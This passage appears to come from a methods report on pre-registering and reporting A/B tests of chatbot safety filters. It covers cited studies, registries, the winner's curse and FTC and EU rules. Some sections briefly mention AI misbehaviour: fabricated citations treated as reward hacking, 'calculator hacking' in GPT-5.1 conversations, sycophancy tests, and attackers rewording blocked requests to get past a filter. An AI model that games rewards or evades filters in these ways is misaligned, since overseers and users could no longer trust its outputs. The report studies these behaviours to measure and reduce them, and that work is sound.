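A plan should cover every possible result. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether asking language models for sources makes them invent more sources. Because models might invent more simply by writing more, Naboulsi also asked for equally long answers without sources. The plan explained how to interpret the result if the request for sources caused at least 5 points more invention than the request for length, and if the two were within 5 points of each other. It had no rule for what to conclude if the request for length caused at least 5 points more invention.

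Early data from one model then pointed towards that opposite result. Naboulsi drafted an amendment under which the hypothesis would have survived all three possible outcomes. The draft failed two rounds of critical review, and the final version counted a gap of 5 points in the wrong direction as a loss. The main experiment found a gap in the predicted direction, of 12.6 points under the registered procedure and 28.4 after corrections, so Naboulsi never needed the new rule. A "launch only if" rule avoids this kind of omission, because any result it doesn't mention means no launch.

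Missing data can bias a comparison when one group is missing more than another. Naboulsi excluded answers whose sources the checking model could neither confirm nor refute. The plan included a check on whether exclusion rates varied by question type and by the model's stage of training, but no check by subject. The exclusions removed 3.9% of legal answers, compared with 0.03% of academic and 0.1% of medical ones, and Naboulsi could not tell which way this biased the comparison.

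In the running example, task completion has the same weakness. If the grader and users disagree about 10% of tasks, the developer needs about 79,000 survey answers per arm to correct the grader's labels. Suppose 7% of users answer, but 7.35% of dissatisfied users in the candidate arm do. If true completion is 80% in both arms, the estimate from the answers alone is 79.2% in the candidate arm, an apparent fall of 0.8 points that exceeds the 0.5-point limit. Using the answers only to correct the grader's labels removes part of this error. The developer should also publish the share of users who answered in each arm.

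A metric can also fail to measure what its name suggests. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether safety scores change when developers build a model into larger software, such as a system that splits a task among several copies of the model. Gringras registered 500 questions as a test of sycophancy, but they turned out to ask for facts about AI, such as whether the model uses self-attention. In an addendum, Gringras replaced them with questions that did test sycophancy and kept the old ones as a control. A developer can catch such a mistake before filing the plan by reading 100 flagged and 100 unflagged conversations and checking whether "unsafe" describes the difference between them.

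Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, shows why a plan should set a minimum standard for the grader. Kaya studied whether compressing small chat models changes what they refuse, and registered a minimum agreement of 0.60 between the grader and human labels (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement fell below this minimum for two of the three models, so Kaya gave priority to the human labels. For one model, the estimated rise in harmful replies was 19.4 points based on the human labels and only 6.2 based on the grader. Without the rule, Kaya could have chosen which estimate to emphasise after seeing both. Kaya didn't follow the rule completely, and left out the labelling of a further 100 pairs of replies planned for this situation.

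### Where to deposit the plan

A public registry, such as the Open Science Framework, records what the developer filed and when. It also lists the test, so outsiders can ask about results that never appear. But a team can file a plan after seeing the data, so the filing date alone doesn't prove that the plan came first.

A time-sealed registry, which at first shows only a plan's title and date, is as good as a public one once the plan is opened. The registry should control the opening date, because a developer that can postpone it indefinitely can keep its failures hidden.

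A dated repository, in which software records each change to a file, is weaker because the person who saves a change can set its date and later rewrite the history. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tied a plan to an entry in such a repository, then rewrote the history in September 2026 to remove details about the computers used. Leong reports that the plan itself is identical to the last byte and published a list matching old entries to new ones. There is no reason to doubt this, but the repository alone can't prove it. Kaya kept the plan in a private repository and offers its history on request. Such records mainly help a team check its own honesty.

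An outside custodian, such as an auditor or a university, can hold both the plan and the file that links users to arms. The stopping software and the monitor need that file, but the filter's team doesn't. If the custodian gives the team the file only after the plan is final, outsiders have good evidence that the team hadn't compared the arms before then. They still have to trust the custodian, so the developer shouldn't be its only client.

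For a safety filter, it is probably best to make a public entry for every test and have a custodian hold the full plan and the assignment file.

### Keeping security details secret

Most of a plan is useless to an attacker. Knowing that the plan allows refusals to rise by 0.1 points, or that it includes five interim analyses, doesn't help anyone write a jailbreak. The developer can therefore publish the test's thresholds, sample size and decision rule on the first day. The dates and the share of users without the filter might lead attackers to look for unfiltered accounts, so the developer can seal those until the test ends. The custodian can keep the filter's blocking threshold, the grader's instructions and the attackers' methods sealed for as long as they remain sensitive.

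The developer can still commit itself to the secret parts by publishing a hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if even one character of the file changes. Naboulsi used hashes for a related purpose. Publishing all 900 test questions would have let future models train on them, so Naboulsi released two sets of 50 and kept the rest private. Reviewers can request the full set and check that its hash matches the one in the plan. When a correction replaced 45 legal questions, Naboulsi kept the original file and its hash so reviewers can compare the two versions.

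If the only secret in a hashed plan is a number between 1 and 100, anyone can hash all 100 possible versions and see which one matches, so the developer should add some random text to the file first. A dishonest developer could also publish the hashes of ten plans with different thresholds and later reveal only the one that the results satisfied, so the public entry should show exactly one hash for each test.

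### How OpenAI's forecast changed

On 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues filed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by the model. OpenAI described the exercise as a pilot in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model.

Their first hypothesis was that replaying old conversations would predict the rates better than assuming GPT-5.2's rates would continue. The second was that replay would also predict them better than hard prompts would, for the nine kinds of disallowed content that OpenAI tests with such prompts.

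A forecast's score measures how surprising the real number of cases would have been if the forecast were right. The comparison takes the difference between replay's score and the rival method's for each of nine kinds of misbehaviour, then averages the differences. If neither method were better, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one. The test reverses the signs of the differences in all 512 possible patterns and counts how many favour replay at least as strongly as the real data.

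After the first filing, when GPT-5.4 was already in use, the researchers made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They did not change the categories, the measurement period, the hypotheses or the tests. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April.

They then found two errors in the registered inputs. A programming mistake had made the predictions from hard prompts less accurate than they should have been. Somebody had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Both errors had made replay look better against its rivals. The researchers scored all three versions with the same code and published these p-values:

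| Version | What the team knew | Replay against the previous model's rates | Replay against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, first filing | Model not yet released | 0.64 | 0.135 |
| 20 April, amended forecasts | Model released, outcomes not yet seen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, errors corrected | Outcomes seen | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The first hypothesis failed in every version. For the second, 3 of the 512 patterns favoured replay as strongly as the April data did. After the corrections, 24 did, which gives a p-value of 0.047. This is below the usual 0.05 threshold, but Williams and colleagues decline to call it confirmatory because they had seen the outcomes before they corrected the inputs.

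This policy is strict, since the corrections weakened their own case, but it is right. Teams usually look harder for mistakes when a result disappoints them, and outsiders can't know about mistakes nobody looked for. The April figure has a different problem, because it depends on a faulty rival. The only forecasts registered before the release, those of 6 March, supported neither hypothesis. Replay may well be better than hard prompts, but this study is weaker evidence for it than a p-value of 0.006 suggests.

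Readers also have to trust the researchers' statement that nobody had looked at the outcomes before 20 April, because the company held the traffic data throughout and the registry's records show only when the amendment arrived. A custodian holding the data would have helped.

A rehearsal would probably have caught both errors. The developer in the running example can run its whole analysis on last month's traffic, after splitting users at random into two arms that had the same system. The true difference is zero, so a large measured difference would point to a fault in the code. Testers call this an A/A test. The developer can also add a known number of artificial unsafe conversations to one arm and check that the analysis recovers the right figure.

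The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur more often than the audit's detection limit of about 2.9 per 100,000 replies (0.00286%). The audit is assumed to need at least 10 examples of a new kind to detect it. To keep the overall chance of missing any of 10 new kinds to 5%, each kind may have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. A kind that occurs at the detection limit meets that condition because it would appear 20 times on average in about 700,000 replies.

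The audit found nothing new, so the third hypothesis held. This result's main weakness is the assumption that the audit never misses a kind of fault that appears 10 times. The only evidence for this was that the audit would have caught calculator hacking in replayed GPT-5.1 conversations, and that behaviour was fairly common. A subtler fault might appear 50 times without the auditor recognising it. In the running example, the monitor could apply the same method to the candidate arm's 613,000 independent conversations. If the audit found nothing, it would rule out new kinds of harm that occur in more than about 3.3 per 100,000 conversations, subject to the same assumption.

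### Registered studies that departed from their plans

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether models give doctors medical information that they withhold from patients. Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to grade all 3,600 replies under a detailed protocol, but it graded only 245. The plan excluded pilot data, but Gringras added 540 grades from a pilot, which made up more than two thirds of the evidence for the main results.

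The changes affected at least one conclusion. Gringras predicted that every model would withhold enough help to cause harm, and all six did in the analysis as run. Under the registered rules, which excluded empty replies and averaged the scores for each scenario, five models met the criterion and GPT-5.2 missed it (p = 0.08).

Skipping a planned check on the grader did more damage. Gringras had planned to compare Claude's grades with physicians' and to rewrite Claude's instructions if they disagreed too much. Instead, Gringras used the physicians' grades to check a second grader, Gemini 3 Flash. Only seven of the replies that the physicians graded also had a grade from Claude. On a scale from 0 to 4, where higher means a more harmful omission, Claude's average was 1.43 and the physicians' averages were 0.14 and 0.00. Claude would probably have failed the check, though seven replies are very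 few. Like Claude, Gemini found that models withheld more from patients than from doctors, but by 0.22 points instead of 0.38. The direction of the effect therefore seems more secure than its size. Readers can work this out because Gringras published a table comparing what the plan required with what happened.

Leong studied software that raises an alarm when the traffic reaching a safety filter changes. The plan called for 3,600 combinations of filter, type of change and settings, but Leong ran 800, partly because of a design fault. The longest setting needed 500 recent messages and the altered traffic contained only 300, so that setting could never have worked well. A short pilot would have revealed this before registration.

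Leong also registered a set of later experiments and ran four of them at between 6% and 75% of their planned size, partly because the attacks took so long to compute. Using a smaller sample for reasons unrelated to the outcome makes the estimates less precise but doesn't bias them. But Leong also changed some of the planned analyses and, in the main study, chose the eight comparisons to highlight after seeing the results. Leong labels the later experiments exploratory, meaning that they suggest hypotheses but don't confirm them, and the eight comparisons should be labeled exploratory too.

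### Which changes a test can survive

An amendment is a dated change to the registered plan, and a deviation is a departure from it during the analysis. For either, the developer should ask whether it could affect any label, count or threshold, and whether the people who chose it had seen separate results for each arm.

*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports four registered studies of a language model tuned for questions about longevity. Under their plan, the researchers could change their software with just a written note only if the change left the requests to the model, the scoring and the order of calls exactly as they were, and only after a trial run had reproduced the registered hashes. Any other change needed a new registration. They still made two exceptions, waiving one stopping rule for one stage and settling an ambiguous label after seeing the outputs. The second would normally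 be a serious problem, but the reading they chose made a claim fail that would otherwise have been inconclusive.

In the running example, the same change can be acceptable at one time and ruinous at another:

| Change | Nobody who decides has seen results by arm | Somebody who decides has seen them |
|---|---|---|
| Faster software with identical output | Harmless | Harmless |
| Patch against a new jailbreak, in both arms | Disclose | Disclose, with results before and after |
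| Correction of a plain error in a formula | Disclose | Disclose, with both sets of results |
| More conversations, because both arms together have too few unsafe replies | Disclose | Disqualifying |
| New version of the grader | Disclose, and repeat the accuracy check | Disqualifying, unless the old version's result still decides |
| Refusal limit raised from 0.1 to 0.15 points | Disclose, with a reason that isn't the cost of the test | Disqualifying |

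After a disqualifying change, the developer can still publish the data as exploratory, but it has to test the filter again on fresh traffic before claiming that the filter met its criteria. Several disclosed changes can also add up to a disqualifying one, even if there is a good reason for each. If a developer replaces the grader, shortens the measurement period and drops two languages, most people would consider this a different test from the one it registered.

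Researchers sometimes amend a plan after seeing disappointing results but before collecting the data the amendment covers. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), a study of whether AI agents stop searching once they judge the results useless, the researchers kept the plan and its amendments in one append-only document. They froze each amendment before the runs it covered, but wrote one after an earlier hypothesis had failed. This is legitimate as long as readers know about the failure, because otherwise they could mistake a second attempt for a first.

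The most useful column in Naboulsi's table of amendments records what evidence was available when each change was made. The developer of the filter can keep the same kind of log. For example, the entry for day 19 of the test might read: "Patched both arms against a new jailbreak at the security team's request. The monitor has seen the results of the first two looks, but the filter's team has not."

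## What may be claimed when the test is over?

The registered plan determines whether the filter launches, but the developer still has to describe the result to users, customers and regulators. The table shows the four ways the running example can end. The first three tests run to 613,000 independent conversations per arm, and the developer stops the fourth at the first look. All figures are invented, ranges are 90% confidence intervals, and changes in refusals are in percentage points.

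| Result (invented figures) | Strongest true statement | Tempting overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Everything passes. Unsafe conversations: 307 against 184. Refusals: up 0.04 (0.01 to 0.07) | Among logged-in users in March, the filter cut unsafe conversations by more than 20%, and by an estimated 40% (30% to 49%). Refusals of harmless requests rose by about 0.04 points, and task completion fell by less than 0.5 points, if at all | The chatbot is now 40% safer, with no effect on ordinary users |
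| Success, but refusals unresolved. Unsafe conversations: 307 against 184. Refusals: up 0.08 (0.05 to 0.11) | The filter cut unsafe conversations by more than 20%. It also raised refusals, and the developer could not rule out a rise above its limit of 0.1 points | The filter cut unsafe replies by 40% and kept refusals within the limit |
| Limits met, but improvement too small. Unsafe conversations: 307 against 230 | The filter cut unsafe conversations by an estimated 25% (14% to 35%), but the developer did not show the reduction of more than 20% that it required | The filter significantly reduced unsafe replies |
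| Refusal limit broken. Unsafe conversations: 61 against 37. Refusals: up 0.20 (0.13 to 0.27) | The developer stopped the test early because refusals rose by about twice the permitted amount. Unsafe conversations fell, but the data are too few to say by how much | Early results show a 39% fall in unsafe replies |

The claim "40% safer" generalizes from one kind of failure to the whole product. At 200,000 conversations a day, the chatbot would still give unsafe replies in about 60 of them. The claim "no effect on ordinary users" is false, because the interval for refusals excludes zero and the filter probably refuses about 80 more harmless requests a day.

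In the second case, the estimate of 0.08 points is below the limit, but a filter whose true rise was exactly 0.1 would produce an estimate that low or lower about one time in seven. The developer could settle the question by running both systems on the same harmless requests, which would take roughly one day's traffic. Because the developer has already seen the refusal results, it should register this as a new measurement.

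In the third case, "significantly reduced" is true, but it means only that the reduction was more than zero, and the developer had promised more than 20%. The test also didn't prove the filter inadequate, as critics might claim. The interval reaches 35%, so the filter may well be good enough.

The fourth result probably overstates the damage. The stopping rule ends a test when refusals look bad, so the stopped tests include some in which chance made refusals look worse than they were.

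### Why the effect shrinks after launch

A filter launches because its measured effect crossed a threshold, and some filters cross it partly by luck. Suppose a filter truly prevents 30% of unsafe replies. In a test with 100,000 conversations per arm, it meets the 20% criterion only if it appears to prevent about 45% or more, so a passing result overstates its effect by roughly half or more.

Larger tests reduce the problem. With 613,000 conversations per arm and the final look's threshold, the same filter passes about two times in five, and when it passes, its measured reduction averages about 36%. A filter that truly prevents 40% nearly always passes, and its measured reduction then averages about 41%.

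Experimenters call this the winner's curse. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, explain that the exaggeration grows with the noise in the estimate and the height of the threshold, and falls as the true effect gets larger. One remedy is to shrink the estimate towards zero by multiplying it by

*v* / (*v* + *s*²)

where *s* is the estimate's standard error and *v* is the variance of true effects among similar past changes. Suppose the developer's past filters had effects centred on zero with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The small test's 45% has a standard error of about 13 points, so it shrinks to about 32%, close to the true 30%. A measured 40% in the full test has a standard error of 5.6 points and shrinks only to 37%.

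Mudd and colleagues tested shrinkage on 167 experiments at Meta that the company had repeated on new samples. Simple shrinkage brought the first estimates 12% closer to the repeat results, on average. A version that shrinks unusually large effects less brought them 21% closer. Those experiments measured business outcomes, though. A safety team with only three earlier filters can't estimate *v* well, so it will usually learn more from a second measurement than from shrinkage.

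A developer that tests several versions and publishes the best one adds another source of luck to the result. If five versions each truly prevent 40% of unsafe replies, and the developer compares them all with one baseline arm, the best-looking version will show about 45% on average. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes several definitions of the winner's curse. The relevant one for a public claim is the gap between the chosen version's estimate and its own true effect, which here averages about 5 percentage points.

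Even an unbiased estimate can go out of date when the mix of harms changes. Suppose the filter stops 60% of unsafe replies about violence and 10% of those containing bad financial advice. If the baseline's 50 unsafe replies include 30 about violence and 20 containing bad financial advice, the filter prevents 20 of the 50, or 40%. If the mix later changes to 20 and 30, the same filter prevents 15 of the 50, or 30%.

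Attackers also adapt once they can no longer use an unfiltered account. If they find a wording that gets a third of the blocked requests through, a 40% reduction shrinks to about 27%.

### Confirming a claim and letting it expire

After launch, the developer can check the claim using the holdback, the small random group that stays on the old system. The developer has already chosen the filter, so the winner's curse doesn't affect the holdback's estimate, provided the developer publishes that estimate whatever it is and doesn't pool the new data with the launch test's. The plan should fix the date of the check, the threshold and the consequence of missing it. Once available, the holdback result should replace the launch figure in anything the developer publishes.

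If the harm is too serious to leave anyone on the old system, the developer can register a second measurement that doesn't need a control group. It can store every reply that the filter blocks, have people judge which were unsafe, and compare that number with the number of unsafe replies that still reach users. This gives only an upper bound on the effect. In the earlier example of second attempts, the filter blocks 30 unsafe replies, misses 20, and lets through 10 more when refused users reword their requests. It therefore appears to stop 30 out of 60, or 50%. The true reduction is 40%, because 30 unsafe replies reach users with the filter and 50 would have without it.

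Every claim should include the dates of the test and the version of the system tested. It should lapse when the developer replaces the model, retunes the filter or substantially changes the system prompt, because it no longer describes the system in use. The developer could renew it by testing the new version against a newly set threshold.

A claim can become false even if the system hasn't changed, so the developer also needs a rule for withdrawing it. In the running example, the developer could keep the claim only while the lower end of the latest quarter's interval stays above 20%. With a 1% holdback and 2 million conversations a week, the old system handles 260,000 conversations a quarter and gives about 130 unsafe replies. Under this rule, the developer would wrongly withdraw the claim about one quarter in twenty if the filter still prevented 40% of unsafe replies, and would keep it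 less than 1% of the time if the effect had fallen to 10%. Even after withdrawing the claim, the developer could keep the filter, which may still be worth having.

### What US law requires of a safety claim

In the United States, a company must have evidence for an objective product claim before making it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, calls this evidence a reasonable basis. Under the agency's policy statement on advertising (FTC, 1984), the amount required depends on factors such as the consequences of a false claim, the cost of getting the evidence and what experts consider reasonable. A company that advertises "tests prove" must have at least the level of support it advertises.

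Evidence that arrives later doesn't excuse a company that had none when it made the claim, but the FTC may consider that evidence when deciding whether to bring a case or how strict an order to seek. For example, a holdback result from June can't justify an advertisement published in April without evidence, although it could persuade the agency not to bring a case.

Claims about safety features face a higher standard. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* requires competent and reliable scientific evidence, meaning evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively using methods accepted in their profession. It also treats misstating the level or type of support for a claim as unlawful. It requires a randomised trial only for claims that a product treats a serious disease, so a developer doesn't necessarily need an A/B test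 to advertise a filter. But a company that has tested its filter only on hard prompts would take a legal risk by advertising the result as the filter's effect in real use.

The FTC's case against Evolv Technologies, which sells AI weapons scanners, involved both kinds of threshold in this report. According to the FTC, Evolv advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless personal items, and more than 800 schools used them. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. Evolv could have made true claims about detection at one setting and false alarms at another, and still misled a school that could use only one setting at a time.

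The agency also objected to how Evolv described a test. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises the allegation that Evolv promoted a report as fully independent validation without disclosing that it had helped design the experiment and remove negative findings. NBC Chicago reported that Evolv released a 25-page version of the report and withheld a 52-page version, which put the detection rate for knives at 58%.

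Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The December 2024 court order, in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars the company from making claims about detection, false alarms or test results unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. Some schools could also cancel their contracts. Evolv replied that the agency had not challenged the fundamental effectiveness of its technology. That is compatible with the order, which concerns whether the company could support its claims when it made them.

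Ferguson now chairs the agency, which announced an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers on 30 September 2026 and, two weeks later, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the subpoenas concern possible violations of consumer-protection law. Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) noted on 4 November that the agency had announced no formal action against either company and that an investigation is not an accusation. Eight state attorneys general have separately sued OpenAI under consumer-protection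 law, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

Investigators who have both incident records and marketing materials can compare what a company advertised with what it knew. Developers therefore have a reason to register tests, since a dated plan and a complete report are good evidence that they had a reasonable basis for their safety claims. But a failed test also proves that the company knew about the failure, which gives its lawyers reason to worry, and some may advise against testing at all. That advice makes sense only if the company also stops making safety claims, because without a test it has little to support them.

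### Thresholds that regulators require in advance

European law goes further for high-risk AI systems. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to test these systems before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. Because no test can show that a system never fails, a probabilistic threshold can be a rule such as "misses fewer than 2% of cases". The July 2026 amendments postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or exam marking, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

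The article doesn't set the thresholds, so a developer could choose lenient ones. It normally won't cover a general chatbot either. A developer that must comply could still reuse most of a registered plan, because the plan would already specify the metric, the threshold and the method of measurement.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a scheme for medical devices that is closer to pre-registration. Makers of AI devices often want to retrain them after sale, and would normally have to ask the agency to review each significant change. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a maker can submit a plan with its original application that describes the intended changes, how it will develop and validate them, and what effects they may have. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new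 submission.

According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the maker has to carry out each update exactly as its authorised plan specifies, and an update that falls outside the plan or misses its acceptance criteria needs a new submission. For example, a plan for software that detects strokes on brain scans might allow retraining if the new version finds at least 95% of strokes and raises false alarms by less than 1 point. A version that finds 97% but raises false alarms by 2 points would need a new submission, no matter how many more strokes it found.

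The guidance is not binding, and it covers devices whose makers already need permission to sell them. A chatbot developer that registers a plan voluntarily can launch a failed filter without asking anyone. But it could copy the useful part of the scheme by agreeing with an outside monitor on a range of changes, such as adjustments to the blocking threshold, and the criteria each must meet. It could then make those changes quickly and save full review for anything outside the range.

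### What an outsider needs to check a claim

If the developer publishes the counts, a reader can check the main result of the running example in a minute. The counts are 307 unsafe conversations against 184, in arms of equal size. Their ratio is 0.60, the natural logarithm of the ratio is −0.51, and the standard error of that logarithm is √(1/307 + 1/184), or 0.093. Adding and subtracting 1.645 standard errors and converting the results back to ratios gives a range of 0.51 to 0.70, which is a reduction of 30% to 49%. A reader told only of "a 40% reduction" could not rule out counts of 5 and 3, a difference that chance easily produces.

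The interval calculation assumes that conversations are independent, so the developer has to publish how much it widened the interval to account for heavy users. Readers need the number of conversations in each arm before and after exclusions, because losing 1% of conversations can create an apparent effect. For refusals, they need the number of harmless requests and how the developer decided which requests were harmless. If people corrected the grader's labels, readers also need the raw counts.

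Readers also need the registered plan, the result for every outcome in it, a list of deviations and a list of the developer's other tests of the same filter.

Readers still cannot check the labels, because the conversations are private. An outside auditor could relabel a random sample from each arm and publish the disagreement rate. The Evolv case suggests that the auditor should also disclose who designed the test, who paid for it, and whether the developer could change the report before publication.
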